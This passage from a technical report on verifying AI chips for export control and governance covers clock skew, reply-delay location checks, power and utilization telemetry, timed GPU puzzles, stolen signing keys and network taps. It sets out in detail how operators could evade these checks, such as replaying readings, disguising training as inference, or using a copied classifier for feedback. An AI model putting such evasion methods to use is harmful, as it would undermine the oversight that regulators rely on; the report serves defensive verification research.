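The oscillator contains the crystal and produces the clock signal. It is usually separate from the processor, so an attacker can replace it without opening the chip's package.

| Tampering | What the verifier sees | Harmless event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power, which stops the clock | A saved count of elapsed time falls behind by the length of the outage | Power cut or storage |
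| Replacing the oscillator, or moving the chip to another board | Skew jumps to a new value and stays there | Repair with a new board |
| Changing the clock frequency | Time runs fast or slow | New cooling, if the change is small |
| Imitating the chip in software | The skew of another computer, or almost none | Synchronization with a time server |

Uptime resets to zero at each restart, so to show how long an outage lasted, the chip would need to save its total uptime and resume counting from there. If that total fell five hours behind real time on a day when the operator reported only a ten-minute reboot, the operator would have to explain the other four hours and 50 minutes.

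An attacker might replace the oscillator to control the chip's timing during fault injection, or move the chip to a board that is easier to probe. The signing key is inside the chip and the oscillator is outside it, so a jump in clock skew under the same key suggests that the chip is on a different board or that somebody is using a copy of the key. The manufacturer's repair records could confirm a legitimate board replacement.

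Large changes in frequency are easy to recognize. A clock that runs 1% slow has a skew of −10,000 ppm and loses more than 14 minutes a day, which no change in cooling could explain. Brief disturbances, like those used in fault injection, would have no measurable effect on a day's count. Processors change speed during normal operation, so the chip has to keep time with a counter that runs at a fixed rate.

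Clock skew makes careless software imitations easy to spot. Kohno and colleagues measured 200 machines simulated by honeyd, a program that imitates computers to attract hackers, and all of them had almost no skew. After the team told the program's author, the next version gave each machine a random skew. A real chip could also show almost no skew if a time server keeps correcting its clock, so the chip should report its uncorrected count.

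*Cloaking the Clock* (Sagong, Ying and colleagues, 2017) showed that an impostor can copy a particular device's skew. The electronic units in a car send many of their messages at fixed intervals, and some security systems estimate each unit's skew from the arrival times. The researchers made one unit impersonate another by slightly adjusting the intervals between its messages. This deceived two detection systems in every trial, on a prototype network and in a real car. The impostor couldn't change its own crystal, but it didn't need to, because the detectors measured only the timing of its messages. Imitating an AI chip would be even easier for a forger who had stolen the chip's key, because he could work out the right skew from earlier reports and write any time he liked in the new one.

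Small irregularities in a clock's timing may be harder to copy than its skew. *Device Fingerprinting in Wireless Networks* (2015) describes research in which a device acquired the skew of a wireless access point by synchronizing with it. The researchers suggested checking how much the timestamps jitter and how closely they fit a straight line. But a forger could also add artificial jitter, and an auditor would need very frequent reports to notice mistakes in it.

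### Clocks that the operator can adjust

A genuine chip may also report a false time if it relies on a clock that the operator controls. Researchers have studied this problem in the secure enclaves of Intel's SGX, which protect a program and its data from the server's operating system but don't protect the clock. Intel deprecated its trusted-time function in 2020. An enclave can read a counter in the processor, but the operating system can change the counter whenever it interrupts the enclave.

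*An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) tests Triad, a proposed solution in which several enclaves share the time and sometimes consult a remote time server. An enclave works out how fast its counter runs by timing the server's replies. The operating system can't read or forge these encrypted replies, but it can delay some of them so that the enclave misjudges the length of a second. A single compromised machine could also push the other clocks forward, because enclaves in Triad adopt the fastest clock in the group. Even without an attack, clocks in one test drifted at about 110 ppm, far above the 15 ppm allowed by the Network Time Protocol, the usual standard for setting computer clocks over a network.

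*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) improves on Triad by letting enclaves check one another's clocks but not adopt them. Each enclave must repeat the check about every 1.5 seconds and raises an alarm if its counter jumps too far during an interruption. In the experiments, an attacker slowed a Triad clock by 93 milliseconds per second, or more than two hours a day, without detection. The equivalent attack on TriHaRd shifted the clock by no more than 130 microseconds. It also left a trace, because the attacked clock was available only 60% of the time, compared with 99.98% for the clocks that weren't attacked.

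This works only if most of the machines are honest, so, like ROTE, it offers little protection against an operator who owns them all. Trusted Platform Modules can supply verified timestamps, but according to the TriHaRd paper, an attacker can misconfigure a module so that its clock is wrong by up to 32.5%, or nearly eight hours a day. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine's counter from the hypervisor, but an owner could presumably still replace the oscillator that drives it.

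A chip could compare two of its own clocks. In their tests of Triad, Bettinger and colleagues counted how many simple instructions a processor completed while its time counter advanced by 15 million ticks, or about 5 milliseconds. After they removed two outliers, the count was around 632,182 and typically varied by three, so a change of a few parts per million in one clock would show up. If the same crystal drives both clocks, however, slowing it slows both equally, and the comparison would miss the change.

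A GPU and the server's main processor may have separate clock crystals. *Hardware Fingerprinting Using HTML5* (2015) describes an early attempt to measure a GPU's skew against the processor's clock by counting the frames the GPU drew. This method is weak for an auditor because the suspected operator controls the processor's clock. Only a comparison with a clock outside the data center can establish that the chip's clock runs at the right rate.

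### Timing the reply

A verifier can avoid relying on the chip's clock by measuring how long the chip takes to answer. It sends a nonce, starts its own timer and stops it when the signed reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows a distance of at most 150 kilometers. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the device that signed it must be within 750 kilometers, which rules out China.

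Most proposals for locating exported chips rely on delay measurements. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a rudimentary version has worked on NVIDIA's H100, and that NVIDIA has confirmed it is developing its own version, which measures delays to servers NVIDIA runs. The paper suggests that manufacturers could add automated checks through a firmware update. The Chip Security Act would accept any location technique that is "feasible and appropriate" when the act becomes law, so delay measurements could qualify.

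The verifier can narrow down the chip's location by using several servers in known places. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to turn each delay into a distance and find the region that fits all the distances. The result is approximate, because light travels about a third slower in optical fiber than in a vacuum, and cables rarely take the shortest route. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the precision as relatively low.

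The verifier has to choose between a precise estimate of the chip's location and a firm limit on where it could be. The estimate assumes typical network speeds, so an operator could mislead the verifier by delaying replies by different amounts for different servers. If the verifier uses only the speed of light, added delay can make the chip seem farther away but never closer, so the operator can enlarge the possible area but can't exclude the chip's true location.

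The time the chip takes to sign also counts toward the delay. The TrInc smartcard took 230 milliseconds, long enough for light to make a round trip to any point on Earth, so a chip that slow could be anywhere. The verifier could subtract the known signing time, but somebody with a copy of the key might sign much faster on another computer, and the verifier would then underestimate how far away the signer could be. A reply that arrives faster than the genuine chip could sign would be strong evidence of a copied key, but the forger can avoid this by waiting.

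A verifier can't use response delay to check a chip's firmware or what the chip did between checks. The delay doesn't even prove that the chip sent the reply. An operator with an extracted key could run the chip in Shenzhen and answer from an ordinary computer in Singapore. Ansari considers software-based delay checks feasible in the near term, but thinks that versions built into tamper-resistant hardware still need research.

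### Defeating clock and delay checks

Many attacks leave no trace in the clock. Installing old firmware or opening the debug port needn't change the oscillator, and an attacker who works on the chip while it is officially in storage can explain the missing hours. If the chip takes its time from the host, an attacker may need only administrator rights on the server to make the chip sign a false time.

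An operator can also easily excuse a change in skew by blaming a repaired board or a new cooling system, and a verifier watching 100,000 chips will see many of both. The verifier can test these explanations by looking at other chips. New cooling should shift the skew of every chip in the same part of the data center, while a replaced oscillator affects only one board. Without such a check, a shift of a few parts per million justifies little more than asking the operator about it.

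A congested network or a busy server can also slow a reply, but the verifier can keep trying at different times of day. One fast reply is enough to show that the key is nearby, and an honest operator should be able to provide one eventually. A smuggler whose chip is in Shenzhen can't reply fast enough unless he has copied the key.

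## Power, temperature and utilization against the declared workload

A chip can be in the declared place, with genuine firmware and an accurate clock, and still be doing work that its operator hasn't declared. The evidence then has to come from host telemetry. The operator can falsify these readings, but only some combinations are physically plausible, because a chip can't do a lot of computing without using electricity and getting hot.

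### What the readings measure

Power is the rate at which the card uses electricity, in watts. For *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) took several NVIDIA cards apart to see how the cards measure power. Most models since the Kepler generation of 2012 pass the current through a small resistor and record the voltage across it. Older and cheaper cards may only estimate power from how active the parts of the chip are.

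Utilization, as reported by PyTorch's *torch.cuda.utilization*, is the percentage of time during which at least one program was running on the GPU. A program that keeps a small part of the chip busy all day therefore gives the same reading as one that keeps the whole chip busy.

Other readings give a better estimate of how much computing the chip does. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe the one that NVIDIA uses on its own clusters:

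share of peak computing = tensor activity × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

Tensor activity is the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, are working. AI models consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so tensor activity reflects nearly all of their arithmetic. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second (989 teraFLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers. If its tensor cores are active half the time and its clock runs at 80% of the maximum, it is doing 40% of that, or about 396 trillion a second.

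On Hopper and later GPUs, the activity figures come from counters that run continuously, so they include short bursts of work. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum time between readings as 100 milliseconds. The clock speed can change several times a second, but its reading is only a snapshot.

### How computing, power and heat depend on one another

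In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) measured nearly 3,000 training runs on six models of GPU. When arithmetic was the bottleneck, power rose linearly with the amount of computing. On NVIDIA's A100, each additional 1% of peak computing added about 4.5 W. A single line fitted to each GPU had a typical error of about 10%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size (the number of examples the GPU processes at once) reduced the error to about 1%.

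Power draw is a poor guide to the amount of computing when the processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Processing one example at a time, the A100 ran at 0.4% of its peak computing rate and drew 189 W. Processing 128 at a time, it ran at 28.1% and drew 307 W, which is about 70 times the computing rate for 1.6 times the power.

An operator could deceive a verifier who sees only power readings. A chatbot generates its answers one token at a time, which tends to keep the GPU waiting for data from memory. The operator could stop serving the chatbot, train a model instead, and cap the GPU's power at the declared level. The power reading would then match the declaration, even though the chip was doing many times more arithmetic than the verifier expected. If the verifier also received a genuine reading of tensor activity, that reading would be much too high for a chatbot.

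A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. With steady cooling, the difference between the chip's temperature and that of the cooling air or water is proportional to the chip's power. A chip that runs 25 °C warmer than its cooling water at 300 W would run about 54 °C warmer at 650 W. A report of 650 W with no rise in temperature therefore needs an explanation, such as faster fans or more cooling water.

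A hot chip also draws more power for the same work. *Kareus* (2026), a system for saving energy in training, waits five seconds between tests so that heat from one doesn't bias the next. If a chip gets too hot or reaches its power limit, it lowers its clock speed and computes more slowly. The same job can therefore give different readings on a hot afternoon and a cool night without any tampering.

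### How accurate the power sensor is

Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and compared the power readings of those in their own laboratory with an external meter. NVIDIA's documentation gave the error as ±5 W, but they found that it was about ±5% of the reading, or 35 W for a GPU drawing 700 W. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that the documentation now suggests 5% too.

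The error differs from card to card, but each card's readings had an almost perfectly linear relationship with the meter's. A verifier can therefore compare a chip's readings with its own earlier readings more reliably than with another chip's.

A second problem is that the sensor doesn't measure all the time. On the A100 and H100, Yang and colleagues found that it samples 25 milliseconds out of every 100, or 25% of the time. The same short program on an A100 gave readings anywhere from 80 to 200 W, depending on when the samples fell. (This applies to the H100's "instant" reading. Its default reading is an average over one second.)

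For work that lasts hours, these gaps should mostly average out. An operator might try to fit heavy computing into the unmeasured moments, but users can't control when the sensor's cycle starts, and the chip would still get hot.

The program that collects the readings can also distort them. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues, 2025) compared readings from a server with four H100s to those from a calibrated meter. Over whole training runs, energy figures from nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool, had a correlation of 0.99 with the meter's. For single passes through the training data, which took about 12 seconds each, the correlation was only 0.64. The tool should have returned more than 100 samples per pass, but in 39% of passes it returned ten or fewer. A verifier using the tool could have mistaken the missing samples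 for drops in power. Reading the same GPU through NVML, the library the tool uses, gave a correlation of 0.99 for single passes as well.

GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they have used. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) subtracts one total from the next, because one-second averages blur short phases of work. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) does the same for AMD chips. A total is also useful to an auditor because it still includes the energy used while readings were missing. But NVIDIA's total resets to zero when the driver reloads.

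### Eight undeclared hours

Suppose an operator declares that a chip averages 300 W, or 7.2 kWh a day, but trains a model on it at 650 W for eight hours each night.

extra energy = (650 W − 300 W) × 8 hours = 2.8 kWh

The chip uses 39% more energy than declared. A sensor with a 5% error would easily show this, if the readings were genuine.

A verifier with only one meter for a rack of 32 such chips would have much more trouble detecting the hidden training. The training adds 2.8 kWh to the 230.4 kWh the rack should use each day. That is 1.2%, about the error of a meter that is accurate to 1%. The power used by the rest of the equipment also varies. In the server that Kocher and colleagues tested, the power missing from the built-in readings rose from 783 W at idle to 941 W under heavy processor load. This 158 W increase in one server is more than the 117 W that the hidden training adds to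 the whole rack, averaged over the day.

At 40% of the H100's peak, the eight hours hold

0.4 × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 28,800 seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

The 40% is realistic. Pedersen and colleagues consider 35–50% healthy for training, although the NVIDIA clusters they reviewed averaged about 20%. From 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. One chip would need almost nine million such nights to perform that many operations.

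An operator with 100,000 chips could get much closer. If he did this with one chip in every 32, the chips' electricity use would again rise by only 1.2%, but he would complete about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. He could cancel out the increase by slowing some of his declared work. A site's total electricity use therefore isn't enough to rule out a large hidden training run, but genuine readings from each chip would show over 3,000 chips using 39% too much electricity.

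### Telling training from inference

Training adjusts a model's parameters, and inference uses the finished model. In inference, data goes through the model once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. It then updates the parameters. Training repeats these steps, so it can leave a regular pattern in the power readings.

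A daily average hides how a chip's power draw varies. *Minos* (2026) compares two workloads on an AMD MI300X. Language model inference repeatedly pushed the chip above its rated power, while a scientific program left it near idle, at about 170 W, between rare bursts. *Minos* therefore sorts workloads by the distribution of their power readings.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) predicted that the largest training runs would stand out in cloud providers' data. These runs would use tens of thousands of chips at fairly constant utilization, with recognizable traffic between the chips and little to or from the internet. But an operator who wants to hide a training run will try to remove these features.

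In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, taking nine readings every second, including power, temperature, utilization, memory use and clock speeds. They then used a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to detect training from these readings. It classified 98.2% of 30-second stretches correctly.

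It also raised a false alarm on 3.06% of stretches without training. If that rate held in a fleet of 100,000 chips all doing honest inference, about 3,000 of them would appear to be training at any moment. The verifier could raise the threshold for an alarm but would then miss more real training.

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognize them. It detected every disguise it had already seen. The table gives its results for some of the harder ones, including low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

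| Disguise | Detection by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detection by a classifier trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Training at low utilization | 11% | 59% |
| Automatic control of utilization | 0% | 80% |
| Training mixed with 2–20 times as much inference | 52–60% | 87% |
| Disguised training across several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Full training, designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 87% |
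| LoRA mixed with inference, designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43% |

The result for several GPUs is the most encouraging, because training a large model takes more than one chip. The GPUs have to exchange data at every step, which gives an operator more to disguise. But the tests used at most eight GPUs in one server, and all the disguises were written in PyTorch, a standard programming framework. An operator who wrote his own low-level code might disguise the workload better.

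Rahman and Tajdari think energy is the constraint evaders can't escape, because training on a token (a short piece of text) takes about three times as much energy as a forward pass over it. This argument works only if the verifier has its own count of the tokens served. Otherwise, an operator who secretly trains on one million tokens can account for the energy by claiming to have served three million more chatbot tokens than he did.

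Disguising training also slows it down. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current in an H200's power cables with an outside probe and told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. They then tried four disguises, which cut training speed by 28–69% compared with ordinary full training. A classifier not trained on the disguise being tested detected three of them at least 99% of the time, but it detected the fourth, LoRA mixed with inference, only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model.

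An extra rule that checked for the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after studying this disguise, so a new disguise that smoothed out the dip might defeat it. Their inference runs also left out the slow, token-by-token generation of answers, which is much of what a real chatbot does.

### NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

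NVIDIA has already tried to recognize an unwanted workload on cards that other people own. In 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers couldn't get them. That February, NVIDIA released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. The company said the driver, chip and firmware worked together to stop people from removing the limiter.

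A month later, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that turned the limiter off on some systems. It fixed this on later cards and extended the limiter to most of its new gaming range. By August 2021, a mining program called NBMiner could reach about 70% of full speed on the limited cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of them. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which ended the contest before NVIDIA had found a lasting fix.

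NVIDIA's limiter worked for a while against one calculation. Training would be harder to single out, because it takes many forms and shares most of its arithmetic with inference. In another test by Rahman and Tajdari, 101 of 286 non-training configurations had the same balance of arithmetic and memory traffic as training.

The miners could also see at once whether a change to their software worked, because the card slowed down whenever it detected mining. In the last round of Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the evader got similar feedback by running a copy of the classifier, and switched to other work whenever the copy began to flag the workload. Tactics of this kind evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. A verifier should deny operators this feedback by keeping its classifier secret and not telling them immediately which readings set off an alarm.

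### Puzzles with a deadline

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) studies a way to learn about a GPU's workload without trusting any reported number. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and times the response. The response takes longer if other work is using the same part of the GPU.

A timed puzzle is harder to fake than a reading because some hardware has to do the calculation. Each puzzle contains a nonce, so the operator can't prepare the answer beforehand, and a wrong answer fails the check. The operator can slow a chip's answer, but can't make a busy chip answer as fast as an idle one without pausing its other work or getting help from other hardware.

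The team tried four kinds of puzzle.

In a hash search, the GPU tries inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a target. If it makes *R* attempts a second and each succeeds with probability *p*, the search takes 1/(*R* × *p*) seconds on average. Individual times vary widely through luck, so the paper recommends judging the total over at least about 20 puzzles. With 20 puzzles, luck still makes the average vary by about 22%.

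**Repeated squaring.** The GPU starts with a number and repeats

next number = (current number)² mod *N*

about a million times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed up a single chain, and the GPU works on many chains at once. The times are much more regular than in a hash search, so a delay is easier to notice.

**Matrix multiplication.** The GPU multiplies two random matrices, *A* and *B*, each with 32,768 rows and columns, and returns the product *C*. It repeats this with new matrices until a hash of the result is below a target, so the time this takes also depends on luck. To check the product without redoing the multiplication, the verifier picks five random vectors and tests whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr* for each vector *r*. A wrong product passes one check with a probability of at most 1/2, and all five with at most 1/32. The five checks take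 roughly 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication. GPUs round their results, so the verifier has to allow small differences or use exact whole-number arithmetic.

In a memory check, the verifier fills 60 GB of the GPU's memory with random data, then asks at unpredictable moments for a hash that depends on the data. An operator who needs the space could move the data to the server's main memory, but the GPU would then take longer to read it.

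| Puzzle | What it competes for | GPU tested | Effect of other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | General-purpose processors and memory | T4 | A 9 GB language model caused longer delays than a 2 GB one |
| Repeated squaring | General-purpose processors | T4 | Delays depended on which circuits the language model used |
| Matrix multiplication | Tensor cores | H100 | Larger language models caused longer delays |
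| Memory check | Space in the GPU's memory | H100 | Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data had left the GPU |

Because the first three puzzles run continuously, they noticeably raised power draw and memory use in ten-minute tests alongside language models, and they slowed the models. The memory check had almost no effect on power or speed, but it occupied 60 GB on a type of GPU that usually has 80. When the team ran a model with 72 billion parameters, the GPU didn't have room for both, so part of the random data moved to the server's main memory, causing a delay that revealed the move.

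Monfared and colleagues don't propose a threshold for a suspicious delay or give rates of false alarms and missed detections. They describe the puzzles as indicators, not proof. A late answer shows that something else was using the GPU, but that may be the declared work. The puzzles are therefore most useful for checking a chip that should be idle or should have a certain amount of free capacity.

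The operator could also send the puzzle to another GPU. One proposal is to identify the GPU model from tiny rounding differences in its calculations, but another H100 would produce the same differences. An operator with thousands of H100s could keep a few idle to answer puzzles for the rest. The verifier could respond by sending puzzles to all the operator's declared chips at the same time.

If the puzzles come only occasionally, the operator could also pause the hidden work to answer them. The memory check is harder to evade this way than the others, because the operator would have to load up to 60 GB of data back onto the GPU before answering.

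### Training declared as inference

Suppose an operator declares that a group of GPUs serves a chatbot, but mixes LoRA training into the inference. Assume for now that the verifier gets genuine readings and that the operator's disguise works as well as the best one Rahman and Tajdari tried. The classifier then raises an alarm 42.6% of the time, compared with 3.06% for honest workloads, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 14.

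If the operator does this on ten of 100,000 chips, only about 0.14% of alarms will point to one of them. At a site where the verifier already has reason to suspect one chip in ten, about 61% of alarms would be correct. Waiting for repeated alarms may not help, because a legitimate service whose inference resembles training could set off the alarm every day.

The verifier could also limit the memory available for training. Ordinary training needs much more memory than inference with the same model, because the GPU has to store a proposed change to each parameter, along with other working data. If the declared chatbot needs 40 GB of an 80 GB GPU, the verifier could fill most of the rest with random data and check that it stays there. But chatbots use spare memory to serve more people at once, so honest operators would lose capacity. This method also works poorly against LoRA, which needs little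 extra memory.

LoRA is mainly a way to adapt an existing model, though, and an operator who wants to build a new one from scratch would have to hide full training on many GPUs, which the tests suggest is much harder. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the better ones, is more worrying. It now makes up a large part of the training of advanced models, and much of the computing goes into producing the answers, which is inference. Rahman and Tajdari do not include reinforcement learning in their list of types of training run, so the accuracy they report may not carry over to it.

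### Forged readings and ordinary excuses

An operator who controls the server can skip these disguises and edit the readings, or record them on a day of honest inference and resend them later. Replayed readings are especially hard to detect because the power, temperature and utilization all came from a real chip and are consistent with each other. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results depend on preventing such tampering. That would require the chip to protect the path from its sensors, sign the readings together with a nonce, and attest the monitoring software.

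Signed readings could still be false if someone tampered with the sensor. Yang and colleagues mention that some overclocking enthusiasts bypass the resistor used to measure current, so that the card draws more power than its limit allows. The chip would then sign a power reading that was too low. An operator would have to alter each card by hand, which leaves marks an inspector could find, and the cards would run hotter than their reported power would explain.

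Readings are also easy to withhold. According to NVIDIA, if the program that supplies the GPU readings stops working, the Fleet Intelligence agent can continue its other checks. A server could therefore appear online and healthy while the evidence about its workload is missing. The verifier should treat missing GPU readings as a gap even when the rest of the data arrives.

An operator can offer many ordinary explanations for readings that don't match the declared workload, such as a busy day, a new version of the model, a larger batch size or warmer cooling water. Honest users also get their own figures wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 GPUs whose software reported 54% of peak compute, while the hardware counters showed 26%. The software had used a formula that didn't suit the model's design and counted operations that never took place.

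As with a change in clock skew, the verifier can test most of these explanations by looking at other chips that run the same service or share the same cooling. The operator can also rerun the declared workload while the verifier watches. If the chip draws 300 W during the demonstration and 650 W most nights, the weather is not an adequate explanation, and the operator will need to account for the difference in another way.

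## Which signals an attacker can suppress and which are hard to keep consistent

A forged power reading may look normal by itself but still contradict the electricity meter. For each signal, the table lists the easiest way to defeat it and what the signal must still agree with afterwards.

| Signal | Who controls the value | Cheapest way to defeat it | What it still has to agree with |
|---|---|---|---|
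| Device identity | Whoever holds the signing key | Copy the key | Delivery and repair records |
| Firmware measurements | Root of trust | Take over genuine firmware after startup | Reference values, other chips on the same release |
| Security version number | Root of trust | Run an old release that the verifier still accepts | Earlier reports, update records |
| Debug status | Root of trust | Restart before the next check | Repair records |
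| Boot count | Root of trust | Attack before the chip starts counting | Earlier counts, announced maintenance |
| Glitch alarms | Detector circuits on the chip | Aim at a spot far from the detectors | Boot count |
| Report number | Root of trust | Block the request before the chip signs | The verifier's record of its requests |
| Missing reports | Operator | Blame an outage | Reports from machines on the same switch |
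| Uptime and clock skew | Root of trust and the board's oscillator | Leave the oscillator alone | The verifier's clock, boot count |
| Reply delay | Whoever holds the signing key, within the limit set by the speed of light | Answer from a nearby computer with a copied key | Delivery records, inspections |
| Power, temperature and utilization | Operator's server | Replay readings from an honest day | Electricity meters, cooling data, network traffic |

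NVIDIA's GPU claims have no boot count, glitch alarms, report number or uptime, so those rows describe signals that a manufacturer could add.

### The consistency argument

Every verification tool is imperfect, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, so tools often have to cover one another's weaknesses. For AI chips, the argument for combining signals goes like this:

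1. Tampering changes some fact about the chip or its surroundings.
2. Several records depend on that fact.
3. The attacker doesn't control all of those records.
4. He therefore has to make the records he controls match the ones he doesn't, or leave a contradiction.

Tampering almost always changes something, but it may be something that nobody records, such as code in a chip's working memory. A backdoor added at the factory is even harder to detect. It is there before the chip makes its first report, so there is no earlier report from an untampered state to compare with later ones, and the manufacturer's reference values may describe chips with the same backdoor.

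Several records help only if the attacker has to forge them separately. Power, temperature and utilization readings all pass through the operator's server, where one program can replace all three. The signed fields all depend on one key. An auditor who has only Fleet Intelligence therefore has two independent sources, the chip's key and the operator's software, no matter how many values the dashboard shows.

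How many of the records an attacker controls depends on who he is. A dishonest technician may control one server, while a cloud company controls its servers, logs, staff and spare parts. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government colludes with all of its domestic companies, which could include the electricity supplier and the shipping firm. Even then, the attacker doesn't control the verifier's clock, the verifier's archive of old reports, or a foreign manufacturer's repair records. The archive is the cheapest of these to keep. Because of it, an attacker who falsifies a value in June still has to match what the chip reported in March.

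The argument also depends on records precise enough to show that a report is false. For example, a meter with an error of 1% can't be used to detect a false reading that is off by half a percent.

### An operator who runs outdated firmware

Suppose an operator wants to use an old, vulnerable firmware release but has to pass a check at noon every day. He can load the current firmware at 11:45, pass the check with an accurate report, and go back to the old release at 12:15.

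An operator who runs old firmware could load the current release just before each daily check and switch back afterward. If the chip signed its uptime, every report would then show that it had started about 15 minutes earlier, whereas an untampered chip's uptime would usually grow for days. Loading the current release earlier would lengthen the uptime but leave fewer hours on the old one, and the uptime would still never reach 24 hours. A boot count would rise by two a day, or 730 a year. The chip also couldn't work during the restarts, so a meter on the server might record a dip in power before and after every check.

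Checking at random times is simpler than looking for any of these patterns, provided the operator must answer faster than he can change the firmware.

An attacker could instead run an old firmware release that the verifier still accepts, which leaves him nothing to keep consistent. The old firmware may also let him steal the signing key, and he would then no longer need to switch back to accepted firmware for checks.

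### A chip that spends a week in a laboratory

Suppose another operator removes one GPU from a rack for a week. If he claims that the chip went for repair, the manufacturer should have a record of its arrival. He may do better to say nothing and keep sending the chip's reports. The chip can sign a report on a laboratory bench as well as in a server, so once a day he can pause his work on it, forward the verifier's nonce to it and send back a genuine answer. A laboratory 20 kilometers away would add only about 0.2 milliseconds to the reply time.

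The empty slot is harder to hide from a meter on the rack. If the rack holds 32 chips that draw 300 W each, removing one cuts its power use by about 3%. At a site with 100,000 such chips, the drop would be 0.001%, which no site meter would detect. But the operator can fill the slot with a spare GPU that draws the right amount of power, while the chip in the laboratory supplies the right signature. Remote evidence may then contain no contradiction, but an inspector at the rack could plug in a laptop, have the GPU in that slot sign a nonce, and find that it is the wrong GPU.

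After the chip returns, its boot count or clock skew might still reveal the operator's tampering, unless the attack gave him control of the root of trust and he falsifies both in later reports.

### An attacker who holds the signing key

Researchers have forged attestations by extracting signing keys from processors and using them to sign reports of their own.

A valid signature shows only that somebody used the key, so a forger who has the key can choose every signed value. The forged reports can show current firmware, disabled debugging, a plausible boot count and steady clock skew, whatever the real chip is doing. A short program can keep these values consistent with one another and with old reports. A forger is therefore as likely as a sound chip to produce a perfect set of signed fields, so such a set is no evidence either way.

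How long a thief can forge reports depends on which secret he took. If Gu and colleagues are right that a Hopper GPU's report-signing key depends partly on its measured firmware, a thief who copied only that key could no longer use it after an update that changed the firmware. A verifier that suspects theft could therefore require an update, preferably one that also fixes the flaw that allowed the theft. An update wouldn't stop a thief who has the fused secret used to derive that key, or the separate identity key that certifies it, because he could make or certify new signing keys.

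*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying a GPU by timing effects in its memory, without using the manufacturer's key. An ordinary computer with a stolen key would presumably fail this test. But an owner who still has the GPU could run the timing test on it and forge everything else, so a pass would show only that the GPU was available.

To learn anything more, the verifier needs observations that don't depend on the chip's word.

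### Monitoring from outside the chip

Cankaya's 2026 proposal for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treats the AI chips themselves as untrusted. Nobody has built the proposed system yet, but its monitoring equipment is meant to be buildable from off-the-shelf parts and ready in weeks or months. Cameras, sensors or guards would continuously monitor the building's perimeter, the cabling of the monitoring devices, and everyone who enters and what they touch. Inspectors would check seals and the monitoring devices at random. Cankaya aims for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

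**Network taps** are the main source of evidence in this design. A tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. On optical fiber, the tap can be a simple splitter made by fusing two strands of glass, which both sides can inspect under a microscope. The tap hashes the copied traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the original data to an isolated set of computers, which rerun the declared AI job and check that it produces the same output. A chip with forged reports could still do secret work, but its instructions and results would have to cross a tapped cable or travel by an untapped route.

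Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data center's connections to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's cost. Optical taps on the much busier internal links would cost about 0.2–1.5%. Links inside a rack often use copper, which passive splitters can't tap, and he expects suitable devices to be at least a year from manufacture.

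An operator could run a cable around a tap, drop or forge its hashes, tamper with it before installation, or hide data in the timing of permitted traffic. Radio signals and power lines could also carry data out. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, with materials costing less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster. Cankaya aims to keep each hidden channel below kilobits per second, not to block every one. At 1 kilobit per second, sending out a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 35 years. But the same channel could carry about 125 characters of text a second, enough for a secret conversation with a chatbot. Taps are therefore much better at containing a large new model than at preventing all secret use.

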